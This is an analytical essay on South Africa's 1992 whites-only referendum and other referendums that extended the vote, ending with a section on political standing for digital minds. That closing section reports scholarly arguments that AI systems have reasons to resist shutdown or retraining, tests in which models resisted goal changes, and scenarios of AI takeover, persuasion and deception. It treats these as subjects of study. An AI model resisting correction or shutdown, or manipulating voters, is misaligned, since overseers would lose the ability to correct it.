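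The settlement also used the word "substantially". In early 1994 the government and the ANC tried to win over Inkatha and the Conservatives with stronger guarantees for the provinces. De Klerk explained in *Speech to fifth session of the Ninth Parliament* that the final constitution could not "substantially" diminish provincial powers, and dismissed critics who saw something sinister in the word. This time the Constitutional Court decided what it meant, a safeguard white voters had lacked because de Klerk had kept that decision for himself. In September 1996 the court rejected the first version of the final constitution, partly because it had reduced provincial powers too far, and the assembly had to revise it.

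The evidence that de Klerk set out to deceive white voters is weaker. If he had secretly accepted majority rule by March 1992, he would have had little reason to let CODESA fail in May over the size of a blocking minority. He expected a much better result in the 1994 election than he got, and Giliomee thinks the Afrikaner leadership handed over power because it wrongly believed the ANC could not govern without it. De Klerk most likely promised power-sharing sincerely, failed to get it, and then chose not to ask his voters to approve the negotiated outcome.

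He had good reason to fear their answer. In August 1992 two-thirds of whites were "not at all convinced" that their savings and pensions would be safe under a new government. The share who thought that whites and Africans had enough common values for a democracy fell from 59 percent in mid-1992 to about a third by the end of the year, after a series of attacks on whites. Neither question was about the settlement, and many doubters might still have accepted it once the alternative was a return to conflict. About two million whites voted for the NP in 1994, roughly as many as had voted Yes two years earlier, but by then they could choose only which party would represent them under the new constitution.

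## Was it right that only white people voted?

De Klerk would have lost the March 1992 referendum if about 1.4 million people, roughly eight percent of the adults then living in South Africa, had voted No. The excluded majority could not vote against them. The ANC condemned the whites-only vote but asked white people to take part and vote Yes.

### The objection and the advice

In its statement on the result, which Green Left printed, the ANC called it ironic that a test of support for democracy had taken such an undemocratic form. It said that the people with a voice in the matter had never exceeded 17 percent of the population, and that the country's future was "the concern of all South Africans". The 17 percent includes white children, so the share who could vote was smaller.

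The ANC also objected to how de Klerk had called the vote. Together with the Communist Party and the main trade union federation, it accused him of "taking this gamble with the future of our country". He led only one of the many parties at CODESA, but he had made the whole convention depend on the answer of his own voters. The newspaper New Nation pointed out that the National Party alone had decided to hold a referendum and written the question. "It must not be they alone who decide the future," it added.

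A black South African made the complaint more personally in a Los Angeles Times (1992) opinion article after the result. The writer argued that the reforms of the previous two years had been steps towards including black people in decisions, and that this vote had pushed them back to the time before 1990. White voters had held black people to ransom, in the writer's view, because a small minority could have brought about a catastrophe. The writer was also disappointed that the West was insensitive to these feelings. In *South African Referendum*, Paul Keating (1992), the Australian prime minister, did at least combine his congratulations with the hope that this would be the last racially based poll.

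Some ANC leaders opposed the referendum outright. According to South African History Online, Mandela persuaded the organisation to support a Yes because he feared that a No, or even a narrow Yes, could cause chaos in the country. Gill Marcus, a member of the ANC's national executive, told Dixon (1992), in *'No more excuses, no more delays'*, that the ANC rejected "in total the concept of an ethnic referendum" because such votes inflame feelings and make discussion harder. But once de Klerk had called one, she said, the ANC asked every white voter to say Yes, as "a vote for peace" and not for any party or person.

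The advice was also tactical. A boycott or disruptive protests would have helped the far right, and a large Yes would stop de Klerk from using the Conservatives as an excuse for delay. Umsebenzi, the Communist Party's paper, promised that the advance to democracy would continue "whatever the outcome". It also said de Klerk should recognise that 300,000 of the Yes votes would come from people to the left of his party. That estimate was modest, since the DP alone had won 431,000 votes in 1989.

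It was consistent to think the vote illegitimate and still prefer one result to the other, and the ANC had white members who had to decide what to do on polling day. Jeremy Cronin, a member of the Communist Party's central committee, voted Yes. But the advice was risky. New Nation foresaw that a large Yes would allow de Klerk to claim that he spoke for all whites and to take a harder line at CODESA, and his speeches that April suggest that the newspaper was right to worry.

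### The vote of all groups that never took place

Only weeks earlier, on 24 January 1992, De Klerk had told parliament that he was "honour bound" to let the Coloured and Indian electorates, as well as the white one, vote on the new constitution. He also suggested a vote among black people. Sussman traces the idea of a broader vote to June 1990, when Gerrit Viljoen, then De Klerk's chief negotiator, hinted at a referendum for all South Africans. Sussman thinks the idea appealed to the government because it made a white vote look less racial.

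Officials would have counted the votes both nationally and by group, and the government insisted that a majority of white voters also vote Yes. Suppose the electorate had 18 white voters and 82 others, roughly the proportions of 1989. If 74 of the 82 voted Yes and the white voters voted 10 to 8 against, Yes would have 82 of the 100 votes but lose because of the ten white No votes. Mandela called the plan a "white veto", as The Christian Science Monitor reported, and said it was "ridiculous" to negotiate and then consult one ethnic group that might refuse.

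A single count would have removed the veto, and some white politicians supported one. Colin Eglin of the DP told parliament that January that the voters of South Africa as a whole should ratify the constitution. But a single count would not have shown whether white people still supported de Klerk, which was what he needed in February. In the same electorate of 100, Yes could win with 51 votes from the 82 who were not white, even if every white voter said No. The Conservatives would have gone on claiming that he had lost white support.

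De Klerk could have let everyone vote, published the white result separately and promised to resign only if white voters turned him down. That would have answered the Conservatives while recording what everyone else thought. But white voters would still have had the power to remove the government. There were also practical obstacles, since South Africa had no common voters' roll and the Referendums Act did not yet cover black Africans.

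Neither obstacle explains why de Klerk left out Coloured and Indian voters. The Act already covered them, and he could have included them by proclamation. When Sussman asked him about it years later, he said that white people were the only constituency that opposed his reforms.

The surveys do not support de Klerk's reason very well. Kong cites a national survey from July 1990 in which 78.4 percent of white respondents supported the talks between the ANC and the NP, compared with 74.5 percent of all respondents. White opinion may have cooled during the by-elections that followed, but black opinion was not unanimous either. Only about 54 percent of black respondents in 1991 agreed, at least to some extent, that de Klerk's policies would bring lasting peace, and the Pan Africanist Congress was boycotting CODESA. Unlike black opponents, white opponents had a party in the dominant chamber that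 could take over the government, so de Klerk's reason is stronger as a point about power than about opinion.

Knowing how a group will vote is also a poor reason to deny it a ballot. De Klerk could have said that his pledge concerned a finished constitution, which did not exist in March 1992. But he held no referendum on the finished text for any group, so the Coloured and Indian electorates never got the vote he had described as a matter of honour.

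### Who decides who may decide?

This dispute raises a problem that every democracy faces. Before a group can vote, someone must decide who belongs to it. A vote on membership would raise the same problem, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people."

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan, another political scientist, gave it its usual name, the boundary problem, in 1983 and held that democratic theory offers no clear guidance on it. The philosopher Robert Goodin has since argued that a people cannot coherently create itself by its own vote, and that anyone whose interests a decision might affect should have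 the right to vote on it.

Committed democrats can disagree about who should vote. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a referendum on the status of Northern Ireland. An old-style Unionist, who wants the territory to stay British, thinks all of the United Kingdom should vote. An Irish nationalist considers the country's borders arbitrary and would not accept the result. Another vote would not help, because they would also disagree about who should take part in it.

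South Africa's case was easier, because the main rival answers all count against a whites-only electorate. If everyone whose interests are at stake should have a say, black South Africans plainly qualified, and perhaps some people in neighbouring countries did too. Dahl later proposed that a democracy should include nearly all the adults who have to obey its laws, which also includes black South Africans. Nor were white voters a people in the nationalist sense, with a shared language and history that might entitle them to decide their own future. A third of them spoke English, and what they had in common was the racial category the state had assigned them.

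Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates three things that have to fit together: the people and places a decision applies to, the people who may take part in making it, and the issues they may decide. In 1992 the first two did not fit, because the decision applied to the whole country but only white people could take part. The Conservatives wanted to close this gap by partition, so that white people would decide only for a white state. The ANC wanted to close it by giving everyone a vote.

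De Klerk's supporters could defend the whites-only vote by arguing that white voters were deciding only whether he should go on representing them at the talks, and that nobody else needed a say in that. ANC members chose their own leaders without asking the NP. This is the best defence of the electorate, and it is partly right, because De Klerk did hold his position through white votes and the Conservatives were disputing his claim to it. But he also governed everybody else. After a No, white voters would probably have chosen a new government for the entire population, while the ANC's supporters could not replace the State President by changing their own leader.

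### What white consent was worth

The case for holding the vote begins with white people's power to obstruct a settlement. In January 1992 de Klerk reminded parliament that only it, "as constituted at present", could amend the constitution. White people also commanded the army and the police. One analyst put the Conservatives' support in the defence force at 70 to 80 percent, though that may have been far too high. Newspapers were speculating about a coup, but Harold Pakendorf, a veteran editor, told Sussman that the English-language press had exaggerated the threat from the right. Still, Sussman counts about 20,000 radicals, and a small fraction of them could have done great damage.

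Sussman draws on the political scientist Yaakov Bar-Siman-Tov to explain how a vote might reduce the danger of violence. When a peace process seems to lack approval through official channels, the public begins to doubt it, and extremists can present violence as a defence of the majority's wishes. De Klerk's by-election defeats were having this effect. The referendum showed armed opponents that they were a minority even among white people.

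The Yes vote probably did discourage some of them, though it is hard to say how many. Far-right attacks continued into 1994. Sussman also gives much of the credit for calming soldiers and officials to the job guarantees in the 1993 power-sharing agreement. Many of them feared losing their jobs, which a referendum could not protect.

The opposing argument is that equal political rights are not a minority's to grant. Black South Africans had as strong a claim to the vote on polling day as they would have in 1994. A Yes result could stop white people from obstructing that claim, but neither result could create or cancel it. Nobody is bound by a majority vote within a group that has no right to decide the matter, and the people who could not vote had never agreed to accept the result.

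After the result, De Klerk said that the white electorate had "reached out" to its compatriots, and much foreign comment praised white voters for their generosity. In *The referendum in South Africa*, de Reuck and de Reuck (1992) objected that white people had made a strategic choice under pressure, and that calling it a moral triumph was at best self-deception. They argued that the story of redemption distracted attention from the townships and from who still owned the country's wealth. Individual voters may have acted from conscience, but their vote was not an act of generosity, because white people owed other South Africans the political rights they had been withholding.

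Kong offers the fullest scholarly defence of the whites-only vote. He argues that a people and its constitution form each other gradually, so it is unrealistic to demand a perfectly constituted people at the outset. The restricted electorate showed that South Africa was not making a clean break with its past, but the vote "set in motion" a wider process with unprecedented public consultation. He therefore considers the referendum an essential part of an inclusive process.

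His account of how constitutions develop is persuasive, but it does not justify letting only white people vote. The ANC was already legal and negotiating at CODESA before the vote, so the referendum protected an inclusive process more than it started one. The defence also depends on the result, although an electorate's right to decide does not depend on which way it votes. If No had won, the same electorate would have interrupted the process that is supposed to justify it.

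### Useful without being required

White consent could have mattered a great deal even if black South Africans did not morally need it. The comparison suggested in the Los Angeles Times is the right one. A family may be wise to pay a ransom and may feel relieved when the kidnapper accepts it, but the payment does not show that the kidnapper had a right to the money.

If white consent had been morally required, a No would have obliged the ANC to stop demanding the vote, or at least to wait until white people changed their minds. Hardly anyone who supported equal rights would accept that. If consent was only useful, a No would have been a dangerous obstacle, but the ANC would have been free to look for another route. The ANC took the second view when it said it would not accept a Conservative victory. De Klerk's promise to resign is consistent with this view too, because a leader who loses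 his voters' support may have to leave office without the people he was negotiating with losing any of their rights.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy* that nobody can say who belongs in an electorate without first saying what makes democracy valuable. This helps explain why people who agreed about apartheid could disagree about the referendum. People who value democracy because it treats everyone as equals will find a racial ballot wrong whatever it achieves, while those who value it mainly because it settles conflicts peacefully may accept one as a step towards a better system.

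But the vote's usefulness justifies less than de Klerk's supporters sometimes claimed. A vote that will probably prevent a war is easier to defend than one that might start it, and de Klerk had good reason to expect a win, though the polls before the campaign did not make it certain. Justifying a vote by its usefulness also rewards whichever group can do the most harm by refusing to cooperate, which is a reason to consult such a group only when there is no safer way to get its cooperation. De Klerk had few safer ways in February 1992, because an election might have handed power to the Conservatives and waiting risked more defeats like the one in Potchefstroom.

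De Klerk was therefore justified in finding out whether white voters would still follow him, and the ANC was justified in helping him get a Yes. But the referendum still wronged the people who could not vote, who would have suffered most from a No. He could have reduced that wrong by including the Coloured and Indian electorates, as the law already allowed, and by saying plainly that black South Africans' right to vote did not depend on the result.

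## When have other electorates voted to admit people they had excluded?

Several electorates have voted to admit people they had excluded, but most of them refused at least once first. The closest parallel to South Africa is Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where white voters in 1979 approved a constitution that let black voters elect most of parliament.

The table covers twelve votes. For Switzerland and Rhodesia, turnout is the share of registered voters who took part. American returns don't give the number of eligible voters, so for the states the last column shows the share of that day's voters who answered the suffrage question, where the returns allow the calculation.

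| Who voted, and on whose vote | Date | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York men, black men without property | November 1860 | – | – | 36.4% | – |
| Connecticut men, black men | 2 October 1865 | 27,217 | 33,489 | 44.8% | – |
| Minnesota men, black men | 1865 | 12,135 | 14,651 | 45.3% | 86% |
| Minnesota men, black men | 1867 | 27,479 | 28,794 | 48.8% | 88–89% |
| Iowa men, black men | 3 November 1868 | 105,384 | 81,119 | 56.5% | 96% |
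| Minnesota men, black men | 3 November 1868 | – | – | nearly 57% | 97% |
| New York men, black men without property | November 1869 | – | – | 47% | – |
| New York men, women | 2 November 1915 | 553,348 | 748,332 | 42.5% | – |
| New York men, women | 6 November 1917 | 703,129 | 600,776 | 53.9% | – |
| Swiss men, women | 1 February 1959 | 323,727 | 654,939 | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| Swiss men, women | 7 February 1971 | 621,109 | 323,882 | 65.7% | 57.7% |
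| White Rhodesians, a constitution for all races | 30 January 1979 | 57,269 | 9,805 | 85.4% | 71.5% |

### Black men in the northern United States

After the Civil War, Congress made the defeated southern states let black men vote, but most northern states still refused to. Northern voters supported black suffrage in the South but had little interest in it at home (Smithsonian Magazine, 2021). *The Quest for Black Voting Rights in New York State* (Liebman, 2018) counts referendums on black suffrage in seven northern states and two territories between 1865 and 1868. Voters rejected it in all of them except Iowa and Minnesota.

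In 1826, New York's voters dropped the tax requirement for white men by 127,077 to 3,215, according to the New York Department of State's *Votes Cast for and Against Proposed Constitutional Conventions* (2019). But they left in place a rule that black men could vote only if they owned property worth $250. Voters kept that rule in 1846, with 72.4 percent against equal suffrage, and again in 1860 and 1869. In 1860, Abraham Lincoln won 53 percent of the state's vote on the same day that equal suffrage won 36.4 percent, so many of his supporters must have opposed it.

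Black suffrage would have added very few voters in Iowa. Berrier's *The Negro Suffrage Issue in Iowa* shows from the state census that black people made up at most about half of one percent of the population in the 1860s. A Republican editor used the 1860 figures to predict about 250 new voters. That was too low by the time of the vote, but the black population of 1869 would still have supplied only about 670 voters at the ratio another editor assumed, one voter for every eight people. Opponents therefore campaigned against black people living outside the state. Their candidate for governor in 1865 asked whether Iowans would give the vote to Georgia's 450,000 freed people if they all moved to Iowa.

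Iowa's voters had overwhelmingly rejected a similar proposal in 1857. Berrier's returns give it 14 or 15 percent of the vote, while Dykstra's *The Issue Squarely Met* gives it 10. In 1868, after the Civil War, 56.5 percent voted Yes. Dykstra attributes the change to Republican leaders, who made support for black suffrage a test of loyalty to the party and the Union. The returns fit this explanation. Ulysses S. Grant, the Republican candidate for president, won nearly 62 percent in Iowa that day, only about five points more than black suffrage. The comparable gap in New York in 1860 was about 17 points. Dykstra also accepts that many Iowans still thought black people inferior. Many white South Africans similarly voted Yes in 1992 while objecting to mixed marriages.

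In Minnesota the Republicans changed the ballot as well. After Black suffrage was defeated in 1865 and 1867 (Minnesota Legislative Reference Library, 2013), a Republican senator moved the question onto the party ballot for the 1868 presidential election. The ballot described the measure only as an amendment to "Section 1, Article 7" of the state constitution and did not mention race. The Minnesota Historical Society's *African American Suffrage in Minnesota, 1868* reports that 97 percent of presidential voters answered the question, compared with less than 70 percent for two other questions on a separate ballot.

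Democrats called the wording deceptive, and it may have helped the measure pass. It cannot have been enough alone, because Connecticut's 1865 amendment did not mention race either, and it lost. That amendment, which the State of Connecticut reproduces with the results, would have admitted "every male citizen" who could read and had a good moral character.

### Women in New York and Switzerland

Women made up about half the adult population in both places, so enfranchising them would roughly double the electorate. New York's question was much plainer than Minnesota's. In 1917 New Yorkers voted on whether to approve an amendment "conferring equal suffrage upon women", according to the New York State Woman Suffrage Party's guide for supporters, *How to vote for Woman Suffrage Amendment, Election Day, November 6th, 1917* (1917).

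Support for women's suffrage in New York rose by more than 11 points between 1915 and 1917. The total votes cast differed by only 2,225, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Amendment 2, Women's Suffrage Measure (1915)* and *New York Amendment 1, Women's Suffrage Measure (1917)*. Yes gained about 150,000 votes and No lost about 148,000, so a good part of the change probably came from men who had changed their minds. The United States had entered the First World War in between, and suffragists argued that women's war work had earned them the vote. But the war can't fully explain the change, because on the same day in 1917 Ohio's men rejected votes for women in presidential elections by 568,382 to 422,282 (Ballotpedia, *1917 ballot measures*).

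Swiss men took longer to give women the vote. Swiss parliamentary records from before the 1959 national vote on women's suffrage list 25 cantonal votes on full or partial suffrage for women, all of them defeats. The national government avoided the question for decades, until it tried to make civil defence service compulsory for women and suffrage campaigners answered with the slogan "no duties without rights".

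Both houses of parliament then passed the amendment by more than two to one, but that margin overstated its support. Rielle (2010), in *Der Staat, das ist der Mann* ("The State Is the Man"), explains that many opponents voted for it or abstained because they wanted a popular vote, and some openly hoped that a defeat would keep the question from returning for years. In the campaign, opponents warned of Bolshevism and neglected children, and pointed out that women would outnumber men at the polls.

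Opponents of women's suffrage won Switzerland's 1959 referendum by two to one. *1959 Swiss referendums* takes the totals in the table from the scholarly handbook of election results edited by Nohlen and Stöver. Only three cantons, all French-speaking, voted Yes, with 60.0 percent in Geneva, 52.2 in Neuchâtel and 51.3 in Vaud, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten*. Vaud gave women the vote in cantonal matters on the same day, and nine more cantons and half-cantons had done so by 1971.

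Meanwhile, refusing women the vote had become more embarrassing. Switzerland joined the Council of Europe in 1963 but could not accept the European Convention on Human Rights without reservations, partly because women could not vote. When the government proposed in 1968 to sign with reservations, campaigners protested and the upper house blocked the plan. Rielle (2010) recounts in *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* ("The End of Male Democracy") that the government then had to propose a new women's suffrage amendment, which parliament passed without opposition.

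This time nearly every party and newspaper recommended a Yes. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung betreffend das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung* (1971) reports that 323,882 men voted No, only 155 more than had voted Yes in 1959. Support ranged from 91 percent in Geneva to 29 percent in Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural half-canton. Voters in reluctant places had a safeguard in both votes, because the amendment covered only national affairs and let each canton decide who voted in its own.

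### White Rhodesians in 1979

By 1979 Rhodesia's white government had been fighting black guerrilla movements for years while under international sanctions. Its prime minister, Ian Smith, had reached an "Internal Settlement" with Abel Muzorewa, the leader of a black party that rejected violence. The Patriotic Front, the alliance of the guerrilla movements, was not part of the settlement.

The constitution that came out of the settlement gave every adult a vote but reserved 28 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites. Changing its most protected clauses took 78 votes, so the other 72 members could not do it alone. White voters were therefore approving a finished text that included a minority veto. Later compilations of African election results put the Yes vote at 85.4 percent, compared with 68.7 percent in South Africa. Ina Bursey, who led a party to Smith's right, said that Rhodesians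 had "sold their souls to the devil" and announced that she would emigrate.

The constitution white voters had approved lasted less than a year. Foreign governments withheld recognition, the Patriotic Front fought on, and a conference at Lancaster House in London replaced it at the end of 1979. The new constitution cut the reserved seats to 20 and protected them for only seven years, and white voters did not get a referendum on it.

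### What sets 1992 apart

The table compares these votes with the South African one. Voters in the northern states and New York could refuse without much change to their own lives.

| Vote | Would newcomers outnumber existing voters? | Cost of refusing | Safeguards for existing voters | Had an earlier vote failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, northern states, 1860s | No, they were a tiny minority | Very low | None in Iowa or Minnesota | Yes, in Iowa, Minnesota and New York |
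| Women, New York, 1915 and 1917 | About equal numbers | Low | None | Yes, in 1915 |
| Women, Switzerland, 1959 and 1971 | Slightly | Low in 1959; diplomatic embarrassment by 1971 | Cantons kept their own rules | Yes, in 1959 and in many cantons |
| All adults, Rhodesia, 1979 | By more than twenty to one | War and sanctions | Reserved seats and a veto, in the text | No |
| All adults, South Africa, 1992 | By about five to one | Probable sanctions and unrest | Promised, but not yet negotiated | No |

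In these cases, voters did not resist most when the newcomers would outnumber them. New Yorkers three times refused equal terms to a group of about one percent of the population, while white Rhodesians accepted a huge majority at the first attempt. What voters stood to lose by refusing fits the results better than the size of the excluded group. They stood to lose most in Rhodesia and South Africa, the only two cases here in which voters said Yes without an earlier No. With so few cases this is only a suggestion, and New York's vote on women's suffrage is an exception, because voters switched from No in 1915 to Yes in 1917 although they had hardly more to lose by refusing.

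In South Africa, as in Rhodesia, the newly admitted voters would be a large majority, and white South Africans could not expect to keep a large say after the change. In the other cases the existing voters could expect to, even if women slightly outnumbered men, because men and women did not vote as opposing blocs. Swiss supporters of reform had even reassured conservatives that women leaned to the right.

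White South Africans voted while the terms were still being negotiated, and they were approving the negotiation itself. Swiss, American and Rhodesian voters were all deciding on a text, although Minnesota's ballot hid what the text did.

White Rhodesians could read their safeguards before voting, while de Klerk's voters had only a promise. But the people fighting the Rhodesian war had not agreed to those safeguards, so white approval could not make them last. In South Africa, the ANC was already at the talks and signed the settlement that followed.

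### Why successful votes are a biased sample

Leaders who can choose whether to hold a vote usually do so only when they expect to win. A list of successful votes therefore makes electorates look more willing to admit excluded people than they are.

When leaders call only votes they expect to win, the share of votes that end in Yes can be much higher than the share of electorates willing to admit an excluded group. In an invented example, suppose that 30 out of 100 electorates are willing, and that leaders call a vote only when a private poll predicts a Yes. If the polls are right nine times in ten, leaders will hold votes in 27 of the 30 willing electorates and, by mistake, in 7 of the 70 unwilling ones. Voters will say Yes in 27 of those 34 votes, or 79 percent.

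After the 1959 vote failed, the Swiss government openly put off a second one until more cantons had given women the vote, to spare it "the fate of the first". Many campaigners understandably took this for an excuse, given the government's record of delay. De Klerk chose a referendum over an election for much the same reason, to avoid defeat. The 68.7 percent he won is good evidence of what white voters would accept in March 1992, with that question and that leader, but not of what they would have accepted in 1985.

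Voters agreed to admit excluded people less often when leaders could not avoid a vote or when opponents wanted one. American state constitutions and the Swiss constitution required a popular vote for these changes, and Swiss opponents welcomed the 1959 vote. Voters said Yes in only five of the twelve votes in the first table.

Repeated votes create a second bias. Supporters who lose can try again, as they did in Minnesota and New York, but once the newcomers have the vote, they can help defeat any attempt to remove it. The last vote in a series is therefore often a Yes, and a list of only the final votes leaves out the earlier refusals.

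Any list of referendums is also biased in the other direction. Some of the most willing electorates are missing from it, because a government may simply pass a reform without a referendum where most people already accept it.

### Admission without a popular vote

Legislatures, and occasionally courts, have made many of the largest extensions of voting rights. Britain's parliament extended the vote in stages from 1832 to 1928 without holding a referendum. By 1959, as the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* notes, women could vote in almost all of Europe, and in most countries an elected assembly had made the decision.

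In January 1869 black men could vote in twenty American states, according to *Fifteenth Amendment (Framing And Ratification)*. Congress had required this in ten of them as a condition for readmitting southern states to the Union. Voters had approved black suffrage since the war in only two, Iowa and Minnesota. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade states to deny the vote because of race, then went to the state legislatures for approval.

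New York's legislature ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in April 1869, after Republicans defeated a motion to wait until the state's own voters had decided on equal suffrage. In November the voters rejected equal suffrage and elected a Democratic legislature, which voted to withdraw the ratification. The US secretary of state still counted New York among the 29 ratifying states, one more than required, so the amendment would have passed without it.

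When legislators admit new voters, the existing electorate can punish them at the next election, as New York's may have done in 1869, but by then the newcomers may be voting too. Voters cannot punish judges in this way. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept refusing to let women vote in cantonal affairs until November 1990, when Switzerland's Federal Court overruled them.

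## What does the vote suggest about giving political standing to digital minds?

Everyone these electorates admitted or turned away was human. Some philosophers and lawyers now ask whether digital minds, meaning possible AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, should have political standing. Political standing is a recognised claim to be represented in collective decisions or to take part in them. The 1992 referendum bears on the narrower question of how voters who fear a group of newcomers come to accept them, and what they risk by doing so.

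Nobody has settled whether any AI system has experiences or interests. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) calls it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree, and says many popular theories do not rule out some small degree of consciousness in existing systems. Bostrom and Shulman think a computer running the right processes could be conscious, but philosophers such as John Searle have denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Researchers also disagree about which signs to look for.

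### Proposals and warnings

Much of the discussion starts from the fact that digital minds could be copied. A forum post, *Ideas wanted*, raised the question of what would become of "one person, one vote" in a world of uploads, human minds running as software that anyone with a computer could duplicate. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that, given enough hardware, digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime, and that if each had a vote, they would control welfare payments and the rules of property. They add that a country whose human citizens could duplicate themselves would have the same problem, and would probably change its constitution to stop people from buying elections with copies, for example by making anyone who created copies share a single vote with them.

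*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes the case for standing by describing a hypothetical AI system called Emma, whose mental make-up resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma has no say in the rules she lives under. She cannot vote, own property or freely enter a binding contract, and the company that runs her does not let her develop political views in case they anger its customers. The paper treats this as wrongful disenfranchisement, but the argument depends on Emma having the interests the paper attributes to her.

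In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue for giving AI systems some rights, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems having experiences. They are concerned with capable systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Companies now legally own AI systems and can shut them down or retrain them, so a system that can plan ahead has a reason to resist. They would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, but they call political rights "probably superfluous".

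Others warn about what might follow from granting rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for property and contract rights but cautions that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over by giving digital people "more legitimate power". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of ways AI could lead to everyone's death, includes a scenario in which AI systems win individual rights and then hold elected office. Another forum post, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, objects that Bostrom and Shulman are too conservative and too anthropomorphic because they adapt human-rights thinking to a world it will not fit.

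In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about 50 of the 67 expert panellists forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind appears. Their median forecasts were that 60 percent of citizens would believe in digital minds, 50 percent would support basic protection from harm, and 30 percent would support civil rights beyond that. These are guesses, and the panellists differed widely. On protection from harm, the middle half of the answers spanned more than 33 points.

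Neither of Shulman and Bostrom's papers mentions South Africa. The claims credited to authors below are published, but every comparison with 1992 is this report's inference.

### The cost of refusing

In 1992 white voters expected a No to bring back sanctions and unrest, whereas refusing to give AI systems political standing today would leave the law as it is. That makes a Yes much harder to win. The voter in the earlier illustration said Yes if power-sharing seemed more than 40 percent likely. If refusing were worth 65 to that voter instead of 40, power-sharing would have to seem more than 90 percent likely.

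Salib and Goldstein expect refusing to have worse consequences as AI systems become more capable. In their model of current law, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

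Contracts make peace more valuable over time because they allow trade. In a smaller version of the model, a successful surprise attack is worth 10 points, while each round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side, so three rounds of trade are worth more than the attack. But both sides may still attack if each expects the other to. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they assume.

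South Africa gives some reason to think that political rights would not be superfluous. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants and foreign companies that cannot vote. The planners of apartheid wanted black workers in much the same position, as citizens of a homeland who worked in South Africa without a vote there. This did not bring peace, and the uprising of 1985 and 1986 came several years after the government had recognised black trade unions.

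South Africa is an imperfect test of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the state also restricted where black people could live and own land, so they never had all the rights the proposal recommends. But those restrictions are a problem for the argument. Salib and Goldstein accept that a government could tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became worthless, but reply that governments rarely do this to voteless groups because it would destroy the gains from trade. White governments in South Africa restricted black workers for decades, even while employers complained about the cost.

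### Counterparts who can keep an agreement

De Klerk could negotiate with the ANC because it had recognised leaders and an armed wing that it could order to stop fighting. Digital minds would need something similar to negotiate. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that if existing AI systems had interests, they generally could not defend them against their creators and would need human advocates. Salib and Goldstein cite later tests in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. But resisting retraining is very different from leading a movement that can make an agreement and hold its members to it.

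Enforcement would also be harder. Salib and Goldstein think a contract in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach, so they put their hopes in many small trades. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. The two sides could build one together so that both understood it, but this would fail if either could hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, provided the less capable side could build one that was good enough.

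South Africa's Constitutional Court did similar work when it checked the final constitution against the principles agreed in 1993. Neither side had to worry that the other had planted hidden instructions in the judges.

Humans might also design the wishes of the minds they were negotiating with. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve human privileges. They ask whether this would be permissible, since many people would object to engineering a child's desires this way. They tentatively defend it on the grounds that a programmer has to choose some preferences, whereas parents can leave their children's to nature. Bostrom and Shulman nevertheless warn that informed consent is not a reliable protection when someone has engineered it.

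If the makers of digital minds designed all of them to agree, no rival movement would exist to show that the agreement wasn't genuine. The South African government tried something milder with its township councils and homeland governments, but it eventually had to deal with the ANC. With digital minds, the problem might be harder to notice.

### A leader whom cautious voters trust

White support for talks with the ANC doubled within two years, after de Klerk changed the government's policy. Events abroad also helped to move white opinion. The panel forecast that 30 percent would support civil rights for digital minds, and that support could be just as changeable.

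De Klerk could reassure conservatives partly because he had been one. By analogy, a politician known for caution about AI would probably persuade wary voters more easily than an enthusiast, and far more easily than an executive whose company stood to profit. Salib and Goldstein's approach would suit such a politician. They prefer to argue from human safety partly because they think this is more politically palatable than arguing from the suffering of machines.

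Digital minds might also do much of the work of persuading voters themselves. Most white voters distrusted Mandela's assurances in 1992, but voters might be less guarded with AI systems. In the *Taxonomy*'s scenario, many people come to see their robots as friends because the robots listen patiently and keep secrets. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest limiting people's exposure to such persuasion. Without such limits, a large Yes vote would be weaker evidence of what voters wanted than the 68.7 percent Yes vote in 1992.

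Voters could not simply take an AI system's word about its own experiences either. Many of the robots in the *Taxonomy*'s scenario argue for their own sentience because people have trained or asked them to. Digital minds could also falsely deny having experiences, and the median forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds* was that 11.5 percent of them would do so systematically.

### Safeguards when one side can multiply

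The NP's negotiators relied on special majorities to protect their voters. Such rules protect a minority only while group sizes are fairly stable. White voters knew roughly how many black voters there would be, but nobody could know how many digital minds there would be if they could be copied.

Suppose that 1,000 humans and ten digital minds have one vote each, and that the number of digital minds doubles every week.

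| Weeks | Digital minds | Their share if each has a vote | Their share if copies split the original's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
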